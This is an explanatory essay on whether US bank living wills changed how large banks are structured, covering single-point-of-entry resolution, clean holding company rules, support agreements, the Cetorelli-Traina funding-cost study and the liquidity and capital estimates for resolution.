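# Whether resolution planning changed how large banks are structured and run

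## What a living will is and how regulators can enforce it

A living will, formally called a resolution plan, is a large bank's written account of how it could fail without a government bailout. Regulators use "resolution" to mean selling, restructuring or winding down a failed bank in an orderly way. The bank writes the plan before any trouble starts and files it with its regulators, who can penalize the bank if they find the plan unconvincing. The largest US banks have filed these plans since 2012 under section 165(d) of the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 financial reform law. Regulators still disagree about how much good the requirement has done.

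The living will goes back to the failure of Lehman Brothers, an investment bank that filed for bankruptcy on September 15, 2008. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and takes over failed banks, later called the bankruptcy disorderly and costly, and one of the causes of the financial disruption of late 2008. Lehman had managed its cash centrally from New York while doing business through subsidiaries in many countries. When the parent filed, its London broker-dealer lost its funding and entered a separate British insolvency proceeding the same day. Other parts of the group followed in other courts, where each administrator looked after its own creditors. The US government used public money to keep other firms from failing that autumn.

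*Living Wills*, published by the Congressional Research Service in December 2014, explains that Dodd-Frank provides two ways to handle the failure of a big financial firm. Title I requires living wills, so that the firm can go through ordinary bankruptcy. Title II is a fallback for when bankruptcy would do too much damage. It lets the Treasury Secretary, on the recommendation of other regulators, hand the firm to the FDIC for liquidation. Good living wills would, in theory, make Title II unnecessary.

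### What the plan must contain, and who files it

Section 165, codified in the U.S. Code under *Enhanced supervision and prudential standards for nonbank financial companies*, requires a company to explain how it protects its insured bank from the risks of its other subsidiaries. The company must fully describe its ownership structure, assets, liabilities and contractual obligations. It must also identify its major counterparties and cross-guarantees, and have a process for determining who holds its collateral.

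The law lets the Federal Reserve Board and the FDIC jointly ask for anything else, and they have used that power extensively in their joint rule, *Resolution Plans* (2019), in the eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations. A full plan contains a strategic analysis of what the company would do, how long each step would take, how much money each important subsidiary would need, and what could get in the way. The company must also identify its critical operations, meaning those whose interruption would threaten US financial stability, and match them to its "material entities", the subsidiaries and foreign offices that matter most to those operations or to the resolution itself. The plan also covers the computer systems, shared staff and internal contracts that those entities depend on.

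The company may not assume extraordinary government support, and it must allow for failing in a severe recession. Its board of directors must approve the plan. Only part of each plan is public, so outsiders judge the plans mostly from summaries and the regulators' letters.

If a bank fails, the statute leaves the bankruptcy court or receiver free to ignore the bank's plan. Any value it has must therefore come from what the bank or its regulators learn or change while the plan is being prepared.

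Congress first applied the requirement to companies with $50 billion in assets. In 2018 it raised the threshold to $250 billion but let the Federal Reserve apply the requirement to companies with as little as $100 billion, according to *Resolution Plans Required* (2019) in the Federal Register. The requirements are strictest for the eight American global systemically important banks (G-SIBs): Bank of America, Bank of New York Mellon, Citigroup, Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan Chase, Morgan Stanley, State Street and Wells Fargo. They file every two years, alternating between a full plan and a shorter "targeted" plan that covers capital, liquidity and topics the agencies choose. A middle tier of large banks does the same every three years. The remaining companies file a reduced plan every three years that covers only what has changed.

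The Federal Reserve and the FDIC review every plan together and normally have 12 months to reply. More than 130 institutions had filed at least one plan by the end of 2014, but fewer filed in 2025. The agencies reviewed plans from eight domestic and 56 foreign banks that July, according to the Federal Reserve's *Agencies publish resolution plan feedback letters* (2026), and from another 15 that October, according to its *Agencies publish resolution plan feedback letters for 15 banking organizations* (2026).

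### The other living will: the IDI plan

The FDIC also requires a plan from large insured banks themselves, under a rule it first issued in 2011. This is the IDI plan, for "insured depository institution", and it is easy to confuse with the 165(d) plan because the same group may file both.

165(d) plans and IDI plans differ in who would manage the failure. A 165(d) plan covers the whole group and assumes ordinary bankruptcy, in which the company's own management prepares the filing and proposes a plan to a judge. An insured bank cannot go through bankruptcy. Instead, the FDIC takes it over as receiver and decides what to do with it. An IDI plan is therefore a bank's advice to the FDIC on how to do the FDIC's job, which is roughly Gould's objection in *Remarks of Jonathan V. Gould* (2026). Gould, a former drafter of resolution plans, is the Comptroller of the Currency, who supervises national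 banks and sits on the FDIC's board. He adds that Congress explicitly ordered 165(d) plans, while no statute explicitly mentions IDI plans. In June 2026 the FDIC proposed cutting its planning requirements for big banks (Sanneh 2026, *FDIC proposes slim resolution plans, lower insurance fees*).

The bank failures of 2023 provide little evidence about whether 165(d) planning changed the G-SIBs, although people cite them as proof that living wills do not work. Silicon Valley Bank and First Republic had filed plans only months before they failed, and the FDIC had not finished reviewing them, according to an FDIC notice on FR Tracker. Those were IDI plans, from banks much smaller than JPMorgan Chase. The failures are better evidence of how prepared the FDIC was.

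### Single point of entry

By 2019, all eight G-SIBs had built their plans on the same strategy, called single point of entry, according to the Federal Register's *Final Guidance for the 2019* (2019). Under this strategy, only the top holding company would fail. Its subsidiaries would stay open, with enough capital and cash to avoid insolvency proceedings of their own. Most of the changes that regulators later asked of the banks make sense only in light of this strategy.

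In a hypothetical group, a parent company owns a bank, a broker-dealer (a firm that trades securities for itself and its clients) and a London subsidiary. The parent has raised $50 billion from shareholders and $50 billion by selling long-term bonds. It has put $50 billion into the three subsidiaries as capital, lent $20 billion to the broker-dealer and $10 billion to the London subsidiary, and kept $20 billion in cash.

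Then the group loses $65 billion. Before filing for bankruptcy, the parent puts everything it has left into its subsidiaries. It gives its cash to the bank and cancels its loans to the broker-dealer and the London subsidiary, which turns those debts into capital.

| Subsidiary ($ billions) | Capital at the start | Losses | Support from the parent | Capital afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | 30 | 30 | 20 (cash) | 20 |
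| Broker-dealer | 12 | 22 | 20 (cancelled loan) | 10 |
| London subsidiary | 8 | 13 | 10 (cancelled loan) | 5 |
| Total | 50 | 65 | 50 | 35 |

All three subsidiaries are now solvent, but the parent is insolvent because it owes its bondholders $50 billion and its only assets are the subsidiaries, worth $35 billion. Only the parent files for bankruptcy. In a common version of the strategy, the subsidiaries then pass to a new holding company, which a trust owns on behalf of the old parent's creditors, and they open for business the next morning. Depositors and trading clients lose nothing, while the shareholders lose their whole $50 billion. The bondholders lose $15 billion and recover the rest as the trust sells the businesses or winds them down.

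This works only if the parent has arranged several things in advance. It must have borrowed its $50 billion for years rather than overnight, because overnight lenders would have pulled out at the first bad news and left it with nothing to give. If all the spare money sat in the American bank, British supervisors might doubt that any would reach London and seize the subsidiary there to protect local creditors. The broker-dealer's trading partners must not have the right to terminate their contracts merely because the parent has filed for bankruptcy. The trust also needs businesses that a buyer can take over separately. No American G-SIB has failed since the strategy appeared, so it is untested at that scale.

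### The enforcement ladder

Section 165(d) and the joint rule give the agencies four steps.

1. The Federal Reserve and the FDIC jointly find that a plan "is not credible or would not facilitate an orderly resolution" in bankruptcy, and notify the company of the deficiencies.
2. The company submits a revised plan within 90 days, unless the agencies set another deadline. The revision must set out any changes to its business and corporate structure that it proposes to make.
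3. If the company misses the deadline or the new plan still falls short, the agencies may jointly impose tighter capital, leverage or liquidity requirements, or limit the growth, activities or operations of the company or any subsidiary. These measures last until the company fixes the plan.
4. If two more years pass without an adequate plan, the agencies may order the company to sell particular assets or operations. They must first consult the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a body of federal financial regulators.

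Enforcement is slow. With a year for the first review, 90 days for the revision and two years under restrictions, a forced sale could easily come more than three years after the bank filed the bad plan. Enforcement also requires the Federal Reserve and the FDIC to agree. In 2024 the FDIC judged a weakness in Citigroup's plan to be a deficiency but the Federal Reserve did not, so Citigroup received only a "shortcoming", a milder finding that the agencies can turn into a deficiency next time if the bank does nothing about it. The act also never defines "credible", as the Congressional Research Service pointed out, which leaves the agencies wide discretion.

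Regulators have rarely used their stronger enforcement powers and have never ordered a bank to sell part of its business. In December 2016 they barred Wells Fargo from setting up new international banking entities or buying nonbank subsidiaries because its revised plan had not fixed the deficiencies in its earlier one. They lifted the ban the following April.

The threat of enforcement seems to have mattered more than its use. According to Gould, the big banks treated regulators' guidance as binding, though it is not supposed to be, because the agencies could ultimately break up a company that failed the test. Even mild letters may have some of this effect. *Fed & FDIC cite 'significant uncertainty' in Amex living will* (Sanneh, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the agencies expressed doubts about the feasibility of American Express's plan but issued no formal deficiency. Comptroller Gould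 voted against the letter and objected in a statement that the agencies were raising the prospect of large-scale restructuring without spelling out their concerns (*OCC Comptroller Gould Votes Against Resolution Plan Feedback for American Express*, 2026).

Gould wants to cut the process back, which is a reason to treat these complaints with some care. But they count against the view that the plans were only paperwork. Gould doubts that the documents are useful but also holds that the guidance made banks reshape their organizations, and he could be right about both.

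### The guidance, and three levels of effect

Most of the detailed demands came through guidance and feedback letters, not the statute. The first banks filed in 2012. The agencies added instructions for the 2013 plans, faulted those plans in August 2014, and clarified their criticism in February 2015. In April 2016 they failed five of the eight G-SIBs' 2015 plans and issued new guidance for the plans due in 2017. That guidance covered capital, liquidity, governance, operations, derivatives, and the structure and separability of legal entities. The banks largely followed it, and in December 2017 the agencies told all eight that they had taken important steps. The agencies released much the same guidance for public comment in 2018 and finalized it in February 2019.

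Resolution planning could change a bank in three ways. At the least, the bank writes a document, such as a description of how it tracks its collateral. It might also build a capability, such as being able to produce within hours a list of who holds that collateral, on a day when markets are falling. Finally, it might change its structure or daily practice, for example by moving trading contracts out of the parent company or turning down a deal because it would complicate a resolution.

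For years, regulators have asked banks for more than a written plan. In a May 2026 statement from the Comptroller's office (OCC, 2026), Gould complained that the process had grown from planning to "planning plus capabilities plus assurance of capabilities", where assurance means a framework for showing that the capabilities work. The FDIC's chair, Travis Hill, prefers capabilities to narrative and wants rapid access to critical data during a failure instead of lengthy texts from banks, according to Sanneh (2026) in *FDIC's Hill proposes fundamental resolution-planning reform*. The 2019 guidance also asks managers to consider resolvability in everyday decisions about structure, business and the allocation of capital. The effect on those decisions is the hardest to observe, because a deal that a bank turned down leaves little trace, whereas examiners can test a data system and anyone can count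 subsidiaries.

### Other things that changed the banks

Living wills were introduced alongside many other reforms, so any change in a big bank since 2010 has several possible causes. Section 165, which requires the plans, also requires stricter capital and liquidity rules for the same companies. The G-SIB surcharge, an extra capital requirement that rises with a bank's size, complexity and ties to other firms, gives banks a reason to shrink and simplify. The rule on total loss-absorbing capacity (TLAC) requires G-SIB parents to keep enough equity and long-term debt to absorb losses in a failure, and liquidity rules require banks to hold cash and easily sold securities. The Volcker rule bans most trading on a bank's own account and limits its stakes in hedge funds and private equity funds, which gave banks a reason to close the entities that held them. Many vehicles from the crisis years,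 such as trusts that held mortgages, disappeared because borrowers repaid the loans. Banks also set up some subsidiaries to save tax and close them when the tax law changes. The case that living wills caused a change is strongest when the change follows a specific demand in the guidance or in a feedback letter and none of these other pressures would have produced it.

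## Clean holding companies and the cost of bank funding

Single point of entry works only if the parent's creditors cannot demand their money at short notice and can afford to lose some of it. Since January 1, 2019, the Federal Reserve has therefore restricted what the parents of the eight American G-SIBs may owe. A parent that meets the restrictions is called a "clean holding company".

The restrictions come from the Federal Reserve Board's TLAC rule, *Total Loss-Absorbing Capacity, Long-Term Debt, and Clean Holding Company Requirements* (2017). The 2017 version required each parent to have TLAC of at least 18 percent of its risk-weighted assets, plus a buffer. Risk weighting counts a risky loan more heavily than a safe bond. Part of the total had to be long-term debt, because a bank that fails has usually used up most of its equity. The debt had to be unsecured and free of complicated features,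 and debt due within a year did not count. Regulators have since revised the minimums, effective April 2026, according to the law firm Chapman's *Federal Banking Agencies Adopt Final Rule* (2025).

### What the parent may not owe

The parent may not borrow from outsiders for less than a year. The ban covers deposits, loans against collateral, and longer loans that the lender can call in within a year. In the hypothetical group described earlier, the parent had $20 billion in cash and gave it all to the bank just before filing for bankruptcy. If $15 billion of the parent's debt had been 30-day loans instead of long-term bonds, the lenders would have taken their money back as the losses mounted. The bank would then have received only $5 billion and reopened with that much capital instead of $20 billion.

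One commenter wanted the Board to exempt secured loans, since a lender with collateral is less likely to lose money. The Board refused because bankruptcy would stop the lender from selling the collateral immediately, and a lender who foresees this has a reason to withdraw its funding early. The Board also worried that a loss at the parent could spread through its lenders, many of which are money market funds and similar firms that are themselves vulnerable to runs.

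The parent also cannot enter into derivatives with outsiders, or into repurchase agreements with them, which are short-term loans in the form of a sale and buyback of securities. Bankruptcy stops most creditors from collecting immediately, but it exempts these contracts, so counterparties can terminate them at once and sell the collateral. If many do so at the same time, prices fall and other firms that own the same assets lose money too. Some commenters asked for exceptions for trades that go through a clearing house and for hedges of the parent's own bonds, but the Board granted neither. The parent can still hedge by trading with a subsidiary, which then trades with the market and stays open when the parent fails.

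If a parent guarantees its broker-dealer's contracts, the broker-dealer's clients may have the right to terminate them when the parent files for bankruptcy, even if the broker-dealer is solvent and paying on time. The rule bans new guarantees of this kind, except those covered by separate rules limiting such termination rights. The agencies had proposed those separate rules but not yet finalized them in January 2017.

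That exemption leaves an important step to the bankruptcy judge. JPMorganChase (2025) explains in the public section of its July plan that it would ask the court to let a new holding company take over the old parent's guarantees of derivatives. Failing that, the court could give the guarantees priority over the parent's other unsecured debts. The plan calls for approval within 48 hours of the bankruptcy filing or by 5 p.m. on the next business day, whichever is later. A cleaner parent leaves the judge less to decide, but the strategy still depends on a very quick ruling.

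The rule also bans two arrangements that could pass the parent's losses to its subsidiaries. If the broker-dealer guaranteed the parent's bonds, the bondholders could collect from the broker-dealer. If a bondholder owed money to the London subsidiary, a contract might let him subtract what the parent owed him from that debt. The ban on guarantees probably changed little, since the Board observed that they did not appear to be common, and older law already limited them for insured banks.

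The parent may still owe taxes, wages, rent and money to suppliers. These debts can rank equally with its bonds, but the group may have to pay them in full to keep operating. Bondholders could then complain that they recovered less than they would have in an ordinary liquidation. The rule therefore caps such liabilities at 5 percent of the parent's TLAC, unless the parent's long-term debt expressly ranks below them. JPMorganChase reported $547 billion of TLAC at the end of 2024, which would put its cap at about $27 billion.

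The Board found that operating debts came to between 1 and 4 percent of each parent's equity and long-term debt, which alone would not have exceeded the cap. The cap mattered more for structured notes, which are bonds whose repayment depends on something such as the price of a group of stocks. These notes are hard to value quickly, and their holders are often customers who wanted to bet on the stocks and gave little thought to the bank's credit. The Board expected that several parents would have to limit their outstanding notes, though their subsidiaries may still issue them.

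Some of the cleanup came from a change in which bonds counted as TLAC. One commenter warned that the parents would be at nearly eight times the 5 percent cap in January 2019, largely because the terms of many existing bonds would disqualify them as TLAC. The Board responded by counting bonds issued by the end of 2016 even if they had standard early-repayment clauses or were governed by foreign law. The eight banks also had a shortfall to fill, which the cost analysis published with the rule put at $120 billion (Federal Register 2017). They could cover about $65 billion of it by replacing existing bonds, mostly issued by their bank subsidiaries, with new bonds from the parent. To cover the rest, they would have to replace deposits or other cheap funding with new bonds.

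### The company between the parent and its subsidiaries

A clean parent still has to get its money to the subsidiaries before it files for bankruptcy. The bondholders in the hypothetical group might well object when the parent gives away $50 billion in cash and cancelled loans. Creditors can ask a court to undo a transfer if the company was insolvent at the time and received too little in return. Even a weak lawsuit could delay the money longer than a subsidiary could survive without it.

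JPMorganChase and Goldman Sachs both deal with this by putting another company in the middle. JPMorganChase's is JPMorgan Chase Holdings LLC, an intermediate holding company. It owes nothing to outsiders and owns nearly all the subsidiaries that the parent used to own directly, except the main bank and the bank's own subsidiaries. It also holds a reserve of cash and other assets for use in a crisis. A "secured support agreement" governs how money moves through it:

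1. In ordinary times, the parent keeps passing most of its cash and financial assets to the intermediate company, generally including what it raises by selling bonds. The intermediate company gives the parent a line of credit, so that the parent can still pay its bondholders if dividends arrive late.
2. When the group has only just enough resources left to carry out the strategy, the parent must make a final contribution of nearly everything it still has. It keeps its shares in the bank and the intermediate company, some other excluded assets, and enough money to pay for the bankruptcy.
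3. The intermediate company must then supply capital and cash to any important subsidiary that is running short, as many times as necessary.
4. The parent files for bankruptcy and asks the court to let the intermediate company pass to the new holding company that the creditors' trust owns. The bank moves across as well, and the support continues outside the bankruptcy.

The agreement is "secured" because the obligations in steps 2 and 3 come with liens on the assets that would pay for them. If the intermediate company refused to pay, it would owe damages at least as large as the support it had withheld, and those damages would be a claim on its assets, so its directors would gain nothing by holding on to the money. Any change the parent and the intermediate company make to the agreement has to fit the resolution plan, and JPMorganChase gives it to the regulators.

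The legal argument is strongest for payments by the intermediate company, which has no outside creditors, so hardly anyone would have standing to challenge them. The parent's ordinary contributions are also fairly safe because it makes them while it is solvent. The argument looks weakest for the final contribution, because the parent has outside creditors and makes the contribution shortly before filing for bankruptcy. JPMorganChase responds that the parent took on the obligation and granted the liens when it was healthy, and believes that any challenge would be "without merit". It also argues that creditors would recover more if the businesses stayed open. Both arguments are reasonable, but no court has had to rule on them in the failure of an American G-SIB.

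Goldman Sachs (2017) described a similar arrangement. Its intermediate company is Goldman Sachs Funding LLC, and its contract is the Capital and Liquidity Support Agreement, which includes a subordinated funding note. The arrangement was still in place in 2025, but Goldman Sachs (2025) cautions that the plan assumes the parent and the funding company can meet their obligations under the agreement, and that this and its other assumptions may be wrong. In May 2026 the FDIC and the Federal Reserve announced that they had found no shortcomings or deficiencies in the eight banks' 2025 plans.

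No rule required JPMorganChase and Goldman Sachs to create their intermediate holding companies. These differ from the American intermediate holding companies of large foreign banks, which the Federal Reserve requires when a foreign bank's US business is big enough.

### Which changes came from the plans

The clean holding company bans are binding regulations that would still apply if Congress repealed the living will requirement, so the plans did not legally impose them. It is harder to say whether the Federal Reserve would have written the bans without the plans.

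The single-point-of-entry strategy shaped the rule. The Board defended the bans on short-term debt, derivatives, guarantees and offset rights by explaining how each would protect that strategy. For foreign banks, the requirement varied with the resolution strategy. If the plan was for the American business to stay open while its foreign parent failed, it had to issue its loss-absorbing debt within its own group, and its minimum TLAC was 16 percent of risk-weighted assets. If the plan was for the American business to enter bankruptcy itself, the minimum was 18 percent and it could sell the debt to outside investors.

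But regulators also worked on single point of entry outside the living wills. In December 2013 the FDIC published it as its approach to a Title II case, in which the government takes over a failing firm. The Federal Reserve wrote the TLAC rule to help with both Title II and bankruptcy. Regulators from many countries were also negotiating a common standard for loss-absorbing debt through the Financial Stability Board, which finished it in November 2015, a month after the Federal Reserve proposed its own rule. Regulators would probably have adopted some form of TLAC rule without living wills. The plans deserve some credit for the bans, since they were the main place where each bank had to show how the strategy would work for it.

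The case is much stronger for the intermediate companies and support agreements. In the TLAC rule, the Federal Reserve raised the possibility of making parents commit loss-absorbing resources to their American subsidiaries but did not require it, and the banks acted anyway. In April 2016, the agencies found deficiencies in JPMorgan Chase's 2015 plan, and the bank sent them a revision that October. JPMorgan Chase (2017) listed its intermediate company and support agreement among the improvements it had made since the 2015 plan, its last full one. In its 2017 plan, Goldman Sachs defined the capabilities it needed by reference to the April 2016 guidance.

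These arrangements are among the clearest examples of a legal change inside a bank that resolution planning caused. Other post-crisis reforms do not explain them well, because neither a capital surcharge nor a liquidity rule gives a bank much reason to sign a secured contract with its own subsidiaries that takes effect when the parent is about to fail. The prospect of a further Federal Reserve rule may also have encouraged banks to sign these contracts.

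### A test of what investors believed

Investors accept a lower return from a bank if they expect the government to rescue it. The expected rescue is in effect free insurance for them, and it lets the bank raise money more cheaply. If living wills made a rescue less likely, investors should have started demanding a higher return, so a rise in funding costs would be a sign that the policy was working.

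In *Resolving “Too Big to Fail”* (2018), Nicola Cetorelli, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, and James Traina of the University of Chicago looked for such a rise in data on 159 listed US banks from 2009 to 2016. Of these banks, 23 had to file living wills. The largest filed first, in July 2012, followed by others in July 2013 and the rest by December 2013. The staggered dates help separate the effect of the requirement from anything that affected all banks in the same year.

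Cetorelli and Traina first measured what each bank paid for its money. For deposits and other debt, they divided the interest paid by the amount owed. Shareholders have no contractual interest rate, so they used share prices and analysts' forecasts to estimate the return that shareholders were demanding. For example, if a share costs $100 and investors expect it to earn them $8 a year forever, they are accepting a return of 8 percent. If the price falls to $80 and the forecast stays the same, the implied return rises to 10 percent. In the actual calculation, they used about three years of forecasts and then assumed that the bank's profitability would drift toward the industry median over nine years.

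The total cost of capital is an average of these costs, weighted by how much of each kind of funding the bank uses. Before the requirement, the filing banks got about 11 percent of their funding from shareholders, at a cost of about 10 percent a year. The other 89 percent cost about 1 percent a year, so their total cost of capital was roughly 2 percent.

No bank the size of JPMorgan Chase was exempt from filing, so Cetorelli and Traina compared the filing banks with "synthetic controls", artificial banks built by combining data from real ones. Suppose that a filing bank's cost of capital was 2.4, 2.2 and 2.0 percent in the three years before it filed. Bank A, which never filed, had costs of 2.8, 2.5 and 2.2 percent, and Bank B, which also never filed, had costs of 2.0, 1.9 and 1.8 percent. Neither bank is a good match, but their average matches exactly. If that average then falls to 1.6 percent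 while the filing bank's cost falls only to 1.9 percent, the estimated effect of filing is an increase of 0.3 percentage points in the bank's cost of capital.

In their real mixtures, they also tried to match the banks on size, leverage, profitability and several other measures. To see whether a gap might be due to chance, they repeated the exercise on banks that had never filed, treating them as if they had, and checked how often equally large gaps appeared.

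They found that living wills raised the total cost of capital by 0.22 percentage points, about a tenth of the banks' funding costs. The increase is relative, since funding costs fell for nearly everyone in these years but fell less for the filing banks. The effect grew over time and was statistically significant.

Most of the effect came from shareholders, whose required return rose by about 80 basis points. The cost of deposits did not change measurably, as Cetorelli and Traina had expected, because deposit insurance protects most depositors whether or not anyone rescues the bank. They treated the deposit result as a check on their method. Leverage fell by about 1.5 percent by the end of the period, so the filing banks relied somewhat more on equity. They multiplied each bank's estimate by its assets and concluded that the living will requirement had cut the implicit subsidy to large banks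 by about $42 billion a year.

| Bank | Assets in 2011 ($ billions) | Estimated rise in cost of capital (basis points) | Implied cut in subsidy ($ billions a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase | 2,266 | 27 | 6.1 |
| Bank of America | 2,137 | 43 | 9.2 |
| Citigroup | 1,874 | 76 | 14.2 |
| Wells Fargo | 1,314 | 9 | 1.2 |
| Goldman Sachs | 924 | 51 | 4.7 |
| Morgan Stanley | 750 | 32 | 2.4 |
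| Bank of New York Mellon | 326 | 1 | less than 0.1 |
| State Street | 216 | 3 | 0.1 |
| The 15 other filing banks | 2,068 | 18 (average) | 3.8 |
| All 23 | 11,875 | 22 (average) | 41.8 |

The text of the working paper mistakenly attributes the $14 billion effect to Wells Fargo. The paper's table attributes it to Citigroup, as does Cetorelli and Traina's Liberty Street Economics post, *Resolving “Too Big to Fail”* (2018). The headline figures of 22 basis points and $42 billion are the same in the version published in the *Journal of Financial Services Research*, also titled *Resolving “Too Big to Fail”* (2021).

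### How much of the rise came from living wills

The estimates for individual banks fit the bailout explanation only loosely. Banks that looked more dangerous to the financial system in 2011 tended to have bigger increases. But the largest increase, 88 basis points, was at Discover Financial, a credit card company with $69 billion in assets. Investors are unlikely to have counted on a rescue of Discover more than on one of JPMorgan Chase. Bank of New York Mellon and State Street, both G-SIBs, show almost no effect. Cetorelli and Traina write that a few outliers do not drive their average, but the median bank's increase was only 12 basis points, and Citigroup alone accounts for a third of the $42 billion.

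The comparison banks were also much too small. The filing banks had an average stock market value of $40.6 billion, compared with $8.9 billion for their synthetic counterparts. Cetorelli and Traina acknowledge this problem in the journal version, reporting that the ten smallest filing banks averaged about $90 billion and the ten largest of the other banks only about $30 billion. No mixture of regional banks can reproduce a firm with $2 trillion in assets and a global trading business, so anything else that made investors warier of giant banks after 2012 would look like an effect of living wills.

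Stress tests, capital surcharges and liquidity rules could also explain the change in funding costs, because they fell most heavily on the same banks as living wills did, and in the same years. The staggered filing dates do little to separate these effects, since they span only 17 months and the other reforms also targeted banks by size. Comparisons with insured deposits do not help much either, because neither living wills nor higher capital requirements would change the interest rate on those deposits.

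Capital rules are a particular worry because a bank's average cost of funding rises when it replaces debt with more expensive equity. By a rough calculation from the paper's averages, a 1.5 percent fall in leverage would raise the equity share of funding from about 11 percent to about 12.3 percent. Since equity costs about 9 percentage points more than other funding, this would add about 12 basis points to the total cost of capital. The 80-basis-point rise in the cost of equity, which applies to only a ninth of the funding, adds about 9 more. Together they come to 21 basis points, almost the whole effect. This breakdown is only approximate, because Cetorelli and Traina estimated each effect separately and leverage fell most at the end of the period. But it suggests that perhaps half of the $42 billion reflects banks using more equity, which they might have done even if investors had not changed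 what they expected from the government.

The rise in the cost of equity itself is better evidence. A bank with more equity is safer, so its shareholders should accept a lower return, but these shareholders seem to have wanted a higher one. A lower expectation of rescue would explain that, but so would anything else that made investors pay less for the same forecast earnings, such as doubts about the forecasts.

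Cetorelli and Traina argue that their estimate is a lower bound because living wills should also have made banks less likely to fail, which would reduce funding costs and hide part of the effect. They are right about failure risk, but their conclusion assumes that nothing else was pushing costs up. The direct cost of the TLAC rule was probably too small to matter much. The Federal Reserve put it at between $680 million and $2 billion a year, at most a twentieth of the $42 billion. The cost of the other reforms is harder to isolate.

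The result for debt other than deposits is more puzzling. A bailout most directly protects bondholders, so their required return should have risen sharply, but the estimated increase was small and imprecise. Cetorelli and Traina reply that much of this debt, at the largest banks, consists of repurchase agreements and other collateralized borrowing, which is safe with or without a bailout. A change in market rates also takes time to show up in the interest a bank pays on its existing bonds.

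The journal version describes a better test, using the interest rates on newly issued bonds. Cetorelli and Traina compared 22,199 bonds from filing banks with 115,636 from other US financial firms. After the living will policy was announced, the spread over US Treasury bonds of the same maturity was about 20 basis points higher for filing banks than for the other firms. This partly answers the objection. But because the test uses a single announcement date for everyone, it is even less able to separate the effect of living wills from that of the other reforms of the time.

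The timing also casts some doubt on the bailout explanation. The data end in 2016, when the TLAC rule was still a proposal and banks were just setting up their intermediate companies. In April of that year the agencies rejected five of the eight G-SIBs' plans. If living wills had already led investors to stop expecting bailouts, investors had more faith in the plans than the regulators did, perhaps because they expected the regulators to eventually force the banks to improve. The study therefore cannot show how investors reacted to the finished clean holding companies or support agreements.

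The working paper also says in its conclusion that banks seemed to simplify themselves, "as evidence by a decrease in subsidiary count". It gives no estimate to support this. The appendix covers only the cost of capital and leverage, so the paper is not evidence that living wills reduced the number of subsidiaries.

### Other evidence on bailout expectations

Other researchers have reached mixed conclusions. Cetorelli and Traina cite a 2016 study in which Acharya, Anginer and Warburton found no change in the interest rates on bank bonds around the passage of the Dodd-Frank Act, which they took to mean that investors still expected bailouts. That result is consistent with the later findings, since in 2010 no bank had filed a plan and investors had little reason to trust the law's promise to end bailouts.

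By contrast, a 2018 study by Berndt, Duffie and Zhu found that the price of credit default swaps, which pay out if a borrower defaults, rose for large banks in the years after Lehman failed. According to the journal version of Cetorelli and Traina's paper, Berndt and colleagues linked the increase to weaker expectations of a bailout. This supports the broad idea that investors became less confident of a rescue, and it does so for creditors, where Cetorelli and Traina's own evidence is weakest. But the swap prices reflect everything that changed over this period, including the effect of Lehman's own bankruptcy, which showed that the government might let a large firm fail.

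Expectations of government support may have changed again after March 2023, when the US government protected all depositors of Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank, including those with far more than the insured limit, but not shareholders and some bondholders. Depositors at large banks could reasonably conclude that the government would protect them too. Bondholders of a G-SIB parent had less reason to expect protection, because single point of entry is designed to impose losses on them.

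## Cash and capital placed in subsidiaries in advance

A support agreement obliges the parent or an intermediate company to help a struggling subsidiary. Someone still has to work out how much help the subsidiary would need, and whether to place some of the money there before any trouble starts, which regulators call "prepositioning". For this purpose, the Federal Reserve and the FDIC have since 2016 asked the eight G-SIBs for four estimates, which the agencies define in their 2019 Federal Register guidance.

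Two of the estimates concern capital and two concern liquidity, because a subsidiary can run out of either. In the earlier example, the parent cancelled its $20 billion loan to the broker-dealer, which made the broker-dealer solvent again but gave it no cash. If all its lenders had demanded repayment the next morning, it could still have failed.

### The four estimates

| Estimate | What the bank works out | Period |
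|---|---|---|
| RLAP (resolution liquidity adequacy and positioning) | How much liquidity each material entity has or lacks when it stands alone under stress | At least 30 days |
| RLEN (resolution liquidity execution need) | How much liquidity the surviving entities need after the parent files for bankruptcy | From the filing until each entity is stable, at least 30 days |
| RCAP (resolution capital adequacy and positioning) | Whether the group can absorb enough losses, and how to divide that capacity between the parent and the material entities | No set period |
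| RCEN (resolution capital execution need) | How much capital each material entity needs after the filing | From the filing until the strategy is complete |

For RLAP, the bank starts with an entity's high-quality liquid assets, meaning cash at the central bank and securities, such as Treasury bonds, that sell quickly even in a bad market. It subtracts the net amount that would flow out to outsiders and the rest of the group under its internal stress test. It has to do this day by day, since an entity with enough money for the month can still run out on the third day. It must also allow for money that clients, clearing houses or foreign supervisors might hold back. The parent then needs enough liquid assets to cover the entities' combined deficits.

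RLEN has two parts. The first is minimum operating liquidity, which an entity needs to keep running. It covers payments during the day, operating expenses, working capital and delays in moving money within the group. The second is the peak funding need, the largest cumulative net outflow before the entity regains the market's confidence. If an entity has net outflows of $20 billion in the first week and $30 billion in the second, then a net inflow of $10 billion in the third, its peak need is $50 billion.

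The agencies are somewhat more lenient about RLEN than about RLAP. Only high-quality liquid assets can fill a deficit in RLAP, but in RLEN the bank may also count a cautious estimate of what it could raise by selling other assets, and the cash its businesses would earn after the filing. Once an entity is stable, the bank may assume that money can move in and out of it more easily, if it can justify the change.

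To estimate capital under RCAP, a bank likewise starts with the TLAC that the whole group must have and decides where to put it. In the earlier example, the loans to the broker-dealer and the London subsidiary were prepositioned capital, while the parent's $20 billion in cash was a reserve it could send anywhere.

RCEN tests whether the resulting capital would be enough. London reopened with $5 billion of capital. If it needed $6 billion to satisfy its supervisor and trading partners, the plan would fail there even though the whole group had $35 billion. An entity with no capital rules of its own needs about as much capital as rating agencies usually expect for an investment-grade rating. The bank must forecast losses conservatively, but the forecast losses need not total more than the TLAC that the Federal Reserve requires.

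### Why a surplus in one place does not count in another

The following figures are invented and describe a different group from the earlier one. They leave out the parent's own assets.

| Entity ($ billions) | Liquid assets | Outflows under stress | Surplus or deficit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | 100 | 80 | +20 |
| Broker-dealer | 30 | 45 | −15 |
| Foreign subsidiary | 20 | 28 | −8 |
| Whole group | 150 | 153 | −3 |

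If money could move freely between subsidiaries, the parent would need only $3 billion to cover all their needs. Under RLAP it needs $23 billion, because the agencies do not let it use the bank's surplus to cover the other two subsidiaries' deficits.

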